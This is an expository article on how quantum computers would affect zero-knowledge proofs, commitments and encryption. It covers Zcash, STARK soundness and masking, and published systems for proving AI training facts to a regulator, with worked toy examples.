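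Cryptographers therefore want the hash function to have a stronger property, called collapsing. Roughly, it means that an attacker holding a superposition of messages with the same hash can't detect whether someone has measured the message. The attacker is then effectively committed to a single message from the start. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collapsing, though no known attack suggests otherwise.

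### Why replacing the proof system is not enough

A regulator that prepares for a CRQC by switching to a post-quantum proof system still has the old commitments on file. Zcash's developers have studied the same problem for coins. A Zcash note records an amount and its owner, and the network stores only a commitment to it. *Orchard Quantum Recoverability* (ZIP 2005; Hopwood and Grigg, 2025) shows that an attacker could still create money even if Zcash had already replaced its proof system and rebuilt its public list of commitments with a quantum-resistant hash.

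The note commitments are Pedersen commitments, which are points on an elliptic curve. An attacker who knows the discrete logarithms between the public points can create a note worth very little, find a second opening of its commitment with a much higher value, and spend that one. The new proof system would accept the payment because the attacker does know a valuable note that matches a commitment on the list, which makes the claim true as written.

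Hopwood and Grigg keep the commitment formula but change how a wallet chooses r. The wallet used to compute r from a random seed and one other value. Under the proposal, it hashes the seed with the complete contents of the note.

In the toy example, a developer who wants to reopen the commitment 59 as the message 20 needs the blinding number r to be 32. If r has to be a hash of the message and a seed, the developer can only try seeds until the hash of 20 and a seed is 32, which takes about 101 attempts. On Zcash's curve, each attempt succeeds with probability at most about 2^−221, even if matching any of 2^32 existing notes would suffice. Grover's search would need about 2^110 steps.

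Hashing a seed to get the blinding number r makes the commitment's secrecy slightly weaker than choosing r freely. When r is chosen freely, every message fits the commitment with exactly one r, but when r is hashed from a seed, the number of fitting seeds varies by message. There are 2^256 seeds and about 2^254 possible values of r, so a wrong message fits with about four seeds on average, but some messages fit with more and a few with none. An attacker with unlimited computing power could count the seeds for each message and learn which messages are likelier. A CRQC can't exploit this, because Grover's search would need about 2^127 steps to find even one fitting seed for a given message.

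An AI developer could do the same in 2027 by hashing its weights with a secret seed and using the result as r. The proof program wouldn't change, and the regulator wouldn't notice a difference. After the switch to a post-quantum system, the developer would prove that it knows weights and a seed that give the registered commitment under this rule. A developer who had ignored the rule couldn't produce this proof, so the regulator could treat a registration that nobody can reopen as a violation.

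The later proof would take a lot of computation. Hopwood and Grigg's recovery statement involves seven applications of the hash function BLAKE2b, which they say require the most computation, and a note is very short. BLAKE2b reads 128 bytes at a time, so hashing a model with a billion 8-bit weights would take almost eight million applications.

Blockstream, a Bitcoin company, mentions repairing Pedersen commitments another way, by also committing to a hash of the value. For a training run, the developer would have to prove in 2027 that both commitments contain the same weights, so it would do the hashing then rather than later.

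Both methods have to be in place before a CRQC exists. ZIP 2005's new format went live with the Ironwood pool on July 28, 2026, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, which calls the pool recoverable but not quantum-safe. Coins left in the older pools will become inaccessible when the network shuts those pools down. Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* says that the network hasn't yet chosen a post-quantum proof system or fully designed the recovery protocol. A regulator would face a similar deadline for commitments in the old format, and would have to ask developers to register those models again while the openings could still be trusted.

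*Taproot is post-quantum secure when restricted to script-path spends* (Ruffing, 2025) gives some evidence that hashing the contents into a curve commitment works. It studies a Bitcoin payment format that also uses a hash to fix data in a curve point, and shows that a quantum attacker can't open such a point to unexpected data, assuming SHA-256 behaves like a random oracle that the attacker can query in superposition.

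### Files encrypted to the regulator

A proof and a commitment are far too short to contain a model, but an encrypted file sent with them could contain training logs, samples of the data or even the weights, if the regulator asks for them. If the developer sends the file using the elliptic-curve key exchange described earlier, anyone who copies it in 2027 can decrypt it once they have a CRQC.

If the regulator publishes one key g^x and uses it for years, an attacker who finds x can open every file that any developer encrypted to that key. Using a new key for each file would only force the attacker to compute one discrete logarithm per file, and each would take under an hour by the estimates for Bitcoin's curve.

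Even a small encrypted file can undo the protection of a commitment. A developer might keep its weights private but send the regulator an encrypted copy of the blinding number r, so that inspectors can later check an opening. An attacker who decrypts r can remove h^r from the Pedersen commitment and test any guess at the weights against the unblinded result.

*Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, agrees with Thaler that encryption is more urgent to replace than proofs, because no later upgrade can re-encrypt a file that an attacker has already copied. The argument also applies to a regulator's files, but less strongly, because everything on a blockchain is public, whereas an attacker has to tap a connection or break into a server to copy a developer's submission. Intelligence agencies can do both, and they are also the most likely early owners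 of a CRQC.

The remedy is ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in August 2024. It lets two parties agree on a key using a lattice problem that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. Many systems use it in a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange alongside ML-KEM and derives the key from both results. An attacker has to break both to read the file, which protects the developer if someone finds a flaw in the newer scheme. Such a flaw is a real possibility. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* notes that SIKE, a leading candidate in NIST's competition, was broken in 2022 by an attack that needed no quantum computer.

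The extra data is 1,088 bytes per ciphertext, 33 times the size of a curve point. This is expensive on Ethereum, but it makes no difference to a regulator that receives gigabytes of logs. Chrome, Apple's iMessage, AWS and Cloudflare already use post-quantum key exchange, and Go 1.24 programs use the hybrid by default for secure web connections.

A secure connection protects the file only on its way to the regulator. If the developer encrypts the file to the regulator's old elliptic-curve key and uploads it over a hybrid connection, an attacker gets nothing useful from recording the traffic but can still copy the stored file from the regulator's server and open it with a CRQC. The developer therefore has to use ML-KEM for both the file and the connection.

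The regulator may also want a proof that the encrypted file contains the real data and not random bytes. This takes little computation with elliptic-curve encryption, because the proof system can handle the encryption equations easily. ML-KEM's arithmetic uses the small prime 3,329, so it is inefficient to prove in a system built on a much larger prime. The Ethereum post suggests that the sender do the lattice step outside the proof, derive a symmetric key from it, and prove only that they encrypted the data correctly with that key.

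A dishonest developer could then encrypt the file with a key that the regulator can't recover, and the proof would still pass. The post suggests that the recipient can flag a file that decrypts to garbage, but leaves open whether this is good enough. It should be good enough for a regulator if inspectors decrypt each file when it arrives. If they store the files and decrypt them only when they suspect something, they could find out years later that they can't read the one they need.

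## How STARKs compare on each property

Shor's algorithm doesn't work on a STARK, which has no elliptic curve or trapdoor. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues) requires only random numbers that the verifier can choose in public and a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A STARK's soundness is therefore much safer from a CRQC than Groth16's. However, its secrecy depends on more assumptions than Groth16's, and many STARK programs don't provide secrecy at all.

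### Five steps from a computation to a STARK

The two-step program from the PLONK examples also works here. In each step the prover must know a square root of 4 modulo 101, and its secret numbers are 2 and 2.

1. The prover writes out the execution trace, a table with one row for each step and one column for each value that the program keeps track of. The toy trace has one column with a 2 in both rows.
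2. The prover encodes each column as a polynomial. The values f(1) and f(−1) have to be the two secret numbers, and the blinded polynomial from the PLONK example, f(X) = X³ + 3X² − X − 1, equals 2 at both points. Both steps are correct exactly when X² − 1 divides f(X)² − 4, so the prover also computes the quotient.
3. The prover evaluates these polynomials at many extra points and commits to the results with a Merkle tree. It hashes every value, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal one value later, it sends the value and one neighboring hash from each level, and the verifier recomputes the root.
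4. The prover and the verifier run a low-degree test, which shows that the committed values come from polynomials of limited degree. Without this test, the prover could commit to arbitrary numbers and claim that the division left no remainder.
5. The prover replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has committed to so far, which turns the conversation into a single file.

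A STARK applies the same constraint to every row, as the cryptography blogger David Wong explains. This suits zkVMs, which prove that ordinary software ran correctly, because a processor repeats the same few operations, as training does.

FRI, the usual low-degree test, repeatedly halves a polynomial's degree. For example, the prover splits f = X³ + 3X² − X − 1 into its even part, 3X² − 1, and its odd part, X · (X² − 1). Substituting Y = X² gives 3Y − 1 and X · (Y − 1). The verifier sends a random number, say 2, and the prover commits to (3Y − 1) + 2(Y − 1) = 5Y − 3. The verifier then sends another random number, say 4, and the prover combines −3 and 5 into −3 + 4 · 5 = 17, which is a constant, so the test ends.

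The verifier checks the folding at random positions. For example, f(3) = 50 and f(−3) = 2. Half their sum is 26, and half their difference divided by 3 is 8, so the folded polynomial should equal 26 + 2 · 8 = 42 at Y = 9. It does, since 5 · 9 − 3 = 42.

One such check catches a cheater only some of the time, so the verifier repeats it. In *STARK-based Signatures from the RPO Permutation*, Atapoor, Delpech de Saint Guilhem and Kindi (2024) evaluate their polynomials at eight times as many points as the degree requires. Under the proven analysis, a cheater passes each check with probability about √(1/8), or 35%, so each check adds about 1.5 bits of security. The probability of passing all 85 of their checks is about 2^−126.

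These repeated checks explain why STARKs are large. If a piece of a training run has 2^25 rows and the prover evaluates it at 2^28 points, revealing one value takes 28 hashes of 32 bytes each. Revealing 85 values takes about 76 kilobytes, and a proof uses several hash trees. In *Proposal*, a forum thread about adding a STARK check to Bitcoin, a developer of StarkWare's software says a proof from the company's newest prover is about 500 kilobytes. Proving that proof correct with two further STARKs produces a proof of about 50 kilobytes that takes about 30 milliseconds to check.

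### How a forger attacks a STARK

A cheating prover can't change the values behind a Merkle root without finding two inputs with the same hash, but it can search for favorable challenges. The positions the verifier checks come from a hash of the prover's messages, so the prover can slightly alter its last message and hash again until none of those positions holds a false value.

Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK* considers a system with a 192-bit hash function and bounds the success probability of an attacker who computes t hashes by t/2^96 + t²/2^192. The first term bounds the chance that the attacker gets favorable challenges, and the second bounds the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. Starknet measures security by the smallest ratio of t to the success probability. This gives 95 bits, because both terms reach 1 at t = 2^96, where the ratio is 2^96/2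 = 2^95.

The bound requires that a cheater is unlikely to succeed in any single round, a property called round-by-round soundness. Starknet shows why with an artificial verifier that has 96 rounds and accepts anything if the first random bit of every round is 0. A cheater who interacts with this verifier live succeeds with probability 2^−96, but one who derives the random bits from a hash can retry each round until its first bit is 0, which takes about two attempts per round and fewer than 200 hashes in total.

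FRI doesn't have this problem, but the proof came only in 2023, when *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* (Block, Garreta and colleagues) established that FRI stays secure when hashes replace the verifier's challenges. By 2024, systems that use FRI were helping to secure transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars a day, according to *On the Concrete Security of Non-interactive FRI* (Block and Tiwari, 2024).

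### What 100 and 128 bits become

Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that hash-based arguments of this kind remain sound against quantum attackers. In *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024), Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues call this the first such proof for any succinct argument. The 2019 proof models the hash function as a random oracle that the attacker can query on a superposition of inputs, and it requires round-by-round soundness.

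Let ε be the largest probability that one new challenge turns a failing false proof into one that could pass, and let λ be the length of the hash in bits. A quantum attacker who queries the hash t times succeeds with probability at most t²ε + t³/2^λ, up to a constant factor. The t²ε term has the same form as Grover's speedup because the attacker is searching for a favorable challenge. The t³/2^λ term reflects the best quantum method for finding two inputs with the same hash.

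At a 100-bit setting, ε is 2^−100, and t²ε reaches 1 at t = 2^50. With a 256-bit hash, the other term is then 2^150/2^256 = 2^−106, so the hash length doesn't matter. At 128 bits, the attacker needs about 2^64 queries. The table applies the same calculation to Starknet's example and to a setting that would keep 127 bits against a quantum attacker. The last column assumes a single quantum computer that makes one query every microsecond.

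| ε | Hash length | Steps, ordinary computer | Steps, quantum computer | Time for the quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−96 | 192 bits | 2^95 | 2^48 | 9 years |
| 2^−100 | 256 bits | 2^100 | 2^50 | 36 years |
| 2^−128 | 256 bits | 2^127 | 2^64 | 585,000 years |
| 2^−256 | 384 bits | 2^192 | 2^127 | 5 · 10^24 years |

Assuming a microsecond per query is very generous to the attacker, as the estimates for Bitcoin mining showed. Finishing the 36-year search in one year would take about 1,300 such machines. An attacker who stops after one year on a single machine has roughly a 1 in 1,300 chance of success.

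At 100 bits of security, classical hardware might be a bigger threat than a quantum computer. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute roughly 10^21 hashes a second. Classical hardware of that speed would need about 40 years to make 2^100 attempts and about ten billion years to make 2^128. A regulator that wants to rely on a proof for decades should therefore ask for at least 128 bits, even if it isn't worried about quantum attacks.

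The attack also gives the forger much less than the attack on Groth16 or PLONK does, because the forger has to repeat the search for every false proof.

A designer can restore the lost margin by changing parameters. To reach ε = 2^−256, the verifier in Atapoor and colleagues' design would need to make about 171 checks instead of 85 and draw challenges from a larger field. With these changes and 384-bit hashes, the proof would be roughly three times as large.

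The settings also have to match the size of the computation. One part of Atapoor and colleagues' error bound grows with the square of the number of evaluation points. This part is 2^−126 for their signature scheme, which has 2^11 points. With the same settings, it would be 2^−92 for a training run with 2^28 points, a loss of 34 bits before any quantum attack.

### What the quantum theorem leaves open

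The 2019 result assumes that the statement is fixed before the attacker starts, which doesn't quite fit the training example, where the developer chooses its own commitments. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction for a broader class of hash-based protocols and constructs an extractor that works without rewinding the prover.

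Real systems may differ from the protocols in the theorems. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* notes that each product's way of combining proofs and deriving challenges must be checked against the theorems' conditions, and that this analysis is unfinished.

The random oracle is another simplification, because a real hash function is a fixed program. This matters more when one STARK proves another correct, since the prover then needs equations for the hash function itself. Proving standard functions such as Blake3 takes a lot of computation, so designers use newer ones such as RPO, which consist of a few operations in a finite field. Cryptographers have had less time to look for shortcuts in these functions than in SHA-256, and an attacker with a shortcut might not need a quantum computer.

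A regulator could avoid the loss from quantum search by choosing the challenges itself and sending them to the developer. The developer would get one attempt at each challenge, so it couldn't search for a lucky one. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues prove, without a random oracle, that the interactive protocol keeps its original error against quantum attackers, apart from a negligible addition, if the commitments have the collapsing property described earlier.

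The rewinding technique from the graph example doesn't carry over directly to quantum provers. An extractor can save a copy of an ordinary prover and run it again, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Earlier researchers had found a way to repair the prover's state after each run so that it succeeds as often as before, and for their proof, Chiesa and colleagues extended this method to protocols with many rounds.

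A transcript of the interactive version wouldn't convince another state, because only the regulator knows that it chose the challenges at random.

### Claims that relied on a conjecture

Many designers used to assume that each FRI check added twice as many bits of security as anyone had proved, or 3 bits instead of 1.5 in the example above. They relied on a conjecture about proximity gaps, roughly that random combinations of invalid columns almost never look valid. In late 2025, Diamond and Gruen and, separately, Crites and Stewart showed that the strongest form of the conjecture is false. Their results don't give a practical attack on deployed systems, and weaker forms may still be true. But a system with 34 checks, which its designers would have advertised as having about 100 bits of security, has only about 51 proven bits. The Ethereum Foundation has since asked zkVM teams to reach 128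 bits of proven security by the end of 2026.

Better theorems and longer hashes don't protect against programming errors. In March 2026, the security firm OtterSec disclosed that six zkVMs let a forger choose certain values after seeing the challenge that should have depended on them (*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*).

### Hiding the trace

The five steps make a proof sound and short, but they don't make it zero-knowledge. According to the online guide by 0xparti, a STARK without masking exposes values of the trace polynomials. The toy polynomial f(X) = 2 + (b₁X + b₂)(X² − 1) is already masked by the random numbers b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3.

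Suppose the verifier opens f at 3 and 4 and sees 50 and 6. Each of the four possible witnesses fits these values with exactly one choice of b₁ and b₂, so the attacker learns nothing about which one is real. If the proof contains one more independent fact about f, the attacker can work out the witness. The table shows what some such further facts would be for each witness.

| Secret numbers | f(5) | Two pieces of the quotient at 3 | Last number of the FRI test |
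|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 93 | 98 and 35 | 17 |
| 2 and −2 | 13 | 7 and 90 | 98 |
| −2 and 2 | 89 | 0 and 1 | 15 |
| −2 and −2 | 9 | 34 and 87 | 96 |

An attacker who sees any of these columns can identify the witness. Sefranek's attack on the old version of PLONK also used the quotient pieces, but it needed a CRQC to read them from curve points. A STARK opens the values in the clear, so an attacker can carry out the same kind of attack with a laptop.

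Atapoor and colleagues prevent this with four measures, and take the required amounts of randomness from a 2024 note by Ulrich Haböck and Al Kindi:

- The prover adds more random coefficients to each trace polynomial than the proof can reveal. The condition is at least 2(e + n), where n is the number of FRI checks. The number e measures how much larger the field for the challenges is, because one value from a field e times as long reveals as much as e ordinary values.
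- The prover masks the pieces of the quotient by adding a random polynomial to one piece and subtracting it from the next. PLONK's 2022 correction does this with a single random number, but a STARK needs a polynomial with at least n + 1 random coefficients because the verifier opens the pieces at many points.
- The prover adds a completely random polynomial to the combination that goes through the FRI test. The folded values and the last number then look random.
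- The prover hashes a fresh random number, called a salt, into every leaf of the Merkle trees.

The salts are necessary because the proof contains hashes of values that the verifier never opens. If f(5) is the neighbor of an opened value, the proof includes its hash. Without a salt, an attacker could hash the candidates 93, 13, 89 and 9 and see which one matches. A larger mask would also make this guessing harder, but a salt stops it even if the attacker knows everything else about the trace.

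According to Atapoor and colleagues, Haböck and Kindi proved that a protocol that follows their rules is perfectly zero-knowledge before hashing is added, provided that the verifier chooses its challenges honestly. In the finished proof, the challenges come from a hash function, so the regulator cannot pick harmful ones.

The number of random coefficients is easy to miscount. With 85 checks and e = 3, the condition requires 176, and Atapoor and colleagues use 248. Their alternative setting, with 126 checks and e = 2, requires 256, but the scheme still uses 248. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that setting, though this doesn't prove that anything leaks, since the condition may be stricter than necessary.

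The masks add very little work to a proof about training, because they need only a few hundred random coefficients per column and the trace might have 2^25 rows. A prover that needs the column length to be a power of two may have to leave some rows free for these coefficients. In the signature scheme, the trace has only 8 rows, so the mask is 31 times as long as the secret column.

### How strong the secrecy is

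Groth16's secrecy holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A STARK's secrecy depends on its hash function and salts as well as its masks, because the Merkle root is computed deterministically from the whole trace, the masks and the salts.

Atapoor and colleagues calculate how much an attacker can learn in the random oracle model. Suppose the attacker sees P proofs and computes T hashes, the verifier opens q values, and the committed data has length l. Then real and simulated proofs differ by at most

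P · T · (1 + 2ql) / 2^s

where s is the length of the salt in bits. Their example allows for 2^64 proofs, with q at most 2^10 and l at most 2^18, so the difference is about T/2^(s − 94). With 256-bit salts, the attacker would need about 2^162 hashes to learn anything useful.

For a training run split into a billion proofs, with l = 2^28 and 256-bit salts, the same formula guarantees secrecy up to about 2^187 classical hashes. If Grover's search gives the usual square-root speedup, a quantum attacker would still need about 2^94. With 128-bit salts, the guarantee would hold only up to about 2^59 classical hashes. Nobody can lengthen the salts later, so a developer should choose 256 bits even if the regulator accepts a lower level of soundness.

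The bound is statistical in the sense that the attacker can have unlimited computing power, but only limited queries to the random oracle. With unlimited queries, an attacker might learn something about a leaf despite its 256-bit salt, by trying every salt with each guess at the leaf's contents. A correct guess always matches the published hash for at least one salt. With 2^256 possible salts and 2^256 possible hashes, a wrong guess has no matching salt about 37% of the time, so the attacker could rule out many wrong guesses.

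A 512-bit salt closes this gap if the hash has 256 bits. Each guess is then consistent with about 2^256 salts, and that number varies by only about one part in 2^128. Over a tree with 2^28 leaves, the distributions of the commitments to two witnesses differ by at most about 2^−101 in total, even for an attacker who knows the entire table of the random oracle. The commitments therefore hide the witness statistically with no limit on queries, much as PLONK's do. But the calculation treats the hash function as a random table, and nobody has proved that SHA-256 spreads its outputs so evenly. Groth16 needs no comparable assumption.

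No known quantum attack comes close to exploiting this difference, so both a salted STARK and a blinded Groth16 proof should withstand harvesting. Whether a STARK is masked matters far more in practice.

### Which systems hide the witness by default

A product with "zk" in its name may not produce zero-knowledge proofs. In *Proposal*, the developer Abdel suggests that Bitcoin use Stone, a prover that StarkWare has run in production for years. He concedes that a so-called ZK proof may not be zero-knowledge, depending on the implementation, and that "validity proof" would often be a better name. Most blockchain users of STARKs want to compress public transactions, so they have no secrets to protect.

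*STARK by Hand*, a tutorial from RISC Zero, the company behind a widely used zkVM, includes hiding in the ordinary protocol. The prover appends random padding to the trace and evaluates the polynomials only at points outside the trace. RISC Zero writes that the shift to other points disguises the data and that the padding keeps an attacker from working it out. The shift alone wouldn't be enough, because anyone with enough values can undo it. In the toy example without a mask, f would be 2 everywhere, so opening it at 3 would reveal the secret.

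SP1, the zkVM that Google's team used, relies on the Groth16 wrapper for secrecy. Plonky2, a library that combines PLONK-style equations with FRI, has a zero-knowledge option that is off in its standard configuration.

A developer who wants to use one of these systems for a training proof has to check the exact version and settings, and which proofs outsiders will see. If one STARK proves the correctness of thousands of others, only the last one needs masking, as long as nobody outside sees the rest. If a company makes the proofs on machines rented from another firm, that firm sees the entire witness, even if the proofs are masked.

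### A STARK inside a Groth16 proof

Many systems wrap a STARK in Groth16 to get a 128-byte file, as Google's team did. The wrapped proof has Groth16's weak soundness and strong secrecy, even if the STARK inside is unmasked. A developer could combine Groth16's secrecy with the STARK's soundness by publishing the wrapped proof and storing the inner STARK for the regulator to request after a CRQC appears. The developer would then have to add masks and salts to the inner STARK when it makes the proof in 2027.

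### The systems side by side

The table assumes that the software is correct, that any trapdoor was destroyed, and that the developer chose its random numbers well. Halo 2 here means the original version, which builds commitments from a list of public points.

| System | Soundness today | Soundness under a CRQC | Zero-knowledge today | Zero-knowledge under a CRQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Computational | None | Perfect | Perfect, also for stored proofs |
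| PLONK with KZG | Computational | None | Statistical with the 2022 correction | Unchanged with the correction; without it, an attacker can test guesses against stored proofs |
| Halo 2 | Computational, with no trapdoor to leak | None | Statistical if the prover blinds every commitment | Unchanged, also for stored proofs |
| STARK | Computational, often 100 to 128 bits | About half as many bits; larger parameters restore them | None without masking; with masks and salts, statistical in the random oracle model for a limited number of hashes | No known attack with 256-bit salts; an unmasked proof leaks even without a CRQC |
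| STARK wrapped in Groth16 | Computational, as strong as the weaker of the two proofs | None | Perfect if the STARK stays private | Perfect if the STARK stays private |

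## What published proofs of training rely on

Researchers have built about a dozen systems for proving facts about training. Many of them, including the ones that handle the largest models, combine commitments with a technique called sumcheck instead of using Groth16, PLONK or a standard STARK. A quantum computer doesn't weaken sumcheck, so its effect on these systems depends almost entirely on the commitments.

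### From logistic regression to small neural networks

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits Sanjam Garg and colleagues with formulating zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a declared learning algorithm produces that model from that dataset. Garg and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. For a model with about 1,000 weights, Liang and colleagues list an hour to commit, ten minutes to prove and a proof size of 350 megabytes.

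*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves training for a neural network with 10 million weights. Its setting is close to the 2027 example. The prover is an AI company, the verifier is a government agency, and the two agree in advance on the architecture, number of steps, optimizer and learning rates.

The main obstacle was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A finite field of prime size p represents −n as p − n, so no simple equation expresses "less than zero". The prover commits to extra values, including a sign bit for each number. With a scale of 8, the number 37 is 8 · 5 − 3 and its sign bit is 0, so the rounded output is (1 − 0) · 5 = 5. The number −37 is 8 · (−5) + 3 and its sign bit is 1, so the output is (1 − 1) · (−5) = 0. The verifier also checks that each committed bit b satisfies b · (b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

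These commitments separate each layer from the next, so the prover doesn't have to go through the network in order and can stack the same operation from many layers and training steps to prove them together. Using a GPU, Sun and colleagues proved one update of an eight-layer network on 64 images in less than a second.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which uses recursion. After each training step, the developer makes a proof that covers that step and all the earlier ones, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the dataset. Proving each step takes 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights and 16 examples per step.

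Recursion also gives a forger more places to attack. In a 100,000-step run, a developer who can forge the proof for step 99,999 could choose any weights as that step's output and honestly prove only the last step.

Two other systems from 2024 show how much the running time depends on what is being proved. Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per step for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training met a formal privacy standard, and takes about 100 hours for a classifier with 41,000 weights. It is interactive, so the auditor has to stay online throughout and gets no proof file to pass on.

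### Sumcheck in small numbers

Sumcheck lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a layer multiplies the public inputs 2 and 4 by the secret weights 3 and 5 and adds the products. The prover has already committed to the weights. With arithmetic again modulo 101, the output is 2 · 3 + 4 · 5 = 26.

1. The prover writes the weights as w(X) = 3 + 2X and the inputs as x(X) = 2 + 2X. Setting X to 0 gives the first weight or input, and setting it to 1 gives the second.
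2. It sends the product of the two, g(X) = 4X² + 10X + 6. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and computes g(7) = 272, which is 70 modulo 101.
4. The prover opens its commitment to show that w(7) = 17. The verifier works out x(7) = 16 itself and checks that 17 · 16 = 272.

For a longer sum, the prover repeats the procedure, halving the table each time. The longest sum in Liang and colleagues' system has 2^23 terms and takes 23 rounds. A prover that claims a false total passes the check with probability below 2^−248, however powerful its computers are.

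A prover that falsely claims an output of 30 can send 4X² + 6X + 10, which passes the first check because its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 20. At 7 this polynomial equals 248, or 46 modulo 101. The last check therefore requires w(7) = 66, since 66 · 16 = 1,056, which is also 46 modulo 101. The true value of w(7) is 17, so a binding commitment would stop the prover here. But a prover that can compute discrete logarithms can open its Pedersen commitment to different weights, 3 and 12, for which w(7) = 3 + 9 · 7 = 66.

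The soundness theorem in Liang and colleagues' paper likewise adds up the errors of all the sumchecks and table lookups, the error of the argument that opens the commitments, and the chance that someone computes a discrete logarithm. The sumcheck and lookup errors total less than 2^−209. Liang and colleagues take the other two terms to be about 2^−128 each, which gives roughly 127 bits of security. With a CRQC, the chance of computing the logarithm is close to 1, so the theorem no longer gives a useful bound on a cheating prover's chance of success.

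Sumcheck also needs masking to keep the weights secret. In the toy example, anyone who sees g(X) can recover the weights without a quantum computer, by dividing g(0) = 6 by the public input 2 to get 3, and g(1) = 20 by the public input 4 to get 5. The prover therefore commits to a random polynomial beforehand and mixes it into the messages.

### What the newer systems prove

The system that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training proves the loss of a committed model on text that the auditor chooses after the commitment. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The proof doesn't cover the training itself, with its backward passes and optimizer updates, so the computation it takes doesn't depend on how long the developer trained. A developer who had stolen the weights from a competitor could make the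 same proof.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a full proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on an Nvidia A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion, at a length of 512 tokens. They measured the main operations separately on synthetic numbers, added up the times, and interpolated some of the costs. The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes.

Published proofs of training use Pedersen commitments on the BLS12-381 curve in a layout called Hyrax, which arranges the weights in a matrix and publishes one curve point for each row. A model with a billion weights has about 32,768 rows of 32,768 weights, and its commitment is about 1.5 megabytes. Each row gets its own random blinding number, so an auditor can't test guesses about the row's weights.

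They argue in prose that secrecy is perfect, but give no theorem about the whole protocol. Their sketch shows that the blinded commitments carry no information and that masking makes the sumcheck messages look random. It doesn't explain how the prover masks the messages of the inner-product argument, the sub-protocol that opens the commitments. Without masking, that argument ends with the prover revealing one combination of the secret numbers. Standard methods can hide this combination, but PLONK's original specification leaked information through a similar detail, so an AI developer should ask for a full proof before relying on the claim.

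Two fine-tuning systems cover the optimizer. Both prove updates made with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof that a model was trained from a public starting point with a declared training program and a committed dataset. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove at ranks 8 and 16, so proving 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The restrictions that make the run provable raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

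*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter updates for models with billions of weights. It describes proof systems with lower hardware requirements and shorter proving times as a promising direction.

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights each time. It combines sumcheck with Merkle trees, the hash-based commitments that STARKs use. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

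*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, bases the proof on how close the model is to the optimum. Earlier systems prove the whole sequence of steps from the data and a random seed to the final model. A textbook inequality shows why the newer approach can save work. If the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, the distance from the current weights to the best ones is at most the length of the gradient divided by μ. For the loss 2(w − 5)², μ is 4. At w = 5.1 the gradient is 0.4, so the bound is 0.1, which is the exact distance to the optimum. The prover only has to compute one gradient over the data, however many steps training took.

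The inequality doesn't apply to large language models, because their loss has many local minima. A regulator also couldn't use this kind of proof to enforce a limit on operations, because the proof doesn't depend on how the developer reached the final weights.

### What a CRQC would do to each system

Liang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both say that their commitments depend on discrete logarithms, from which we infer that a CRQC would destroy soundness. ZkAudit probably uses elliptic curves, because its proof, at about 9 kilobytes, is much smaller than most hash-based proofs. Li and Fan use Merkle trees, which suggests that soundness would survive, provided that no other part of their system uses a curve-based commitment.

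Size is less helpful for identifying the commitments in larger proofs. Kaizen's proof is 1.63 megabytes and the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is 4 to 6 megabytes, and both sizes are consistent with either hashes or a Hyrax layout on curves. The table marks such cases as dependent on the commitments. Under quantum attack, these systems would lose their soundness if the commitments are curve-based, and would keep about half their bits of soundness if they are hash-based.

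| System | Scale and one proving time | Soundness under a CRQC | Secrecy of stored proofs under a CRQC | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 weights, 10 minutes | Depends on the commitments | Kept if statistical | Conditional |
| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | 10 million weights, under 1 second per step | Lost | Kept if the prover masks every message | Inferred from Pedersen commitments |
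| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | 10 million weights, 15 minutes per step | Depends on the commitments | Kept if statistical | Conditional |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million weights, 328 seconds per step | Probably lost | Kept if statistical | Inferred from the proof's size |
| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA on models with billions of weights | Depends on the commitments | Kept if statistical | Conditional |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA at ranks 8 and 16, 17 to 31 seconds per step | Depends on the commitments | Kept if statistical | Conditional |
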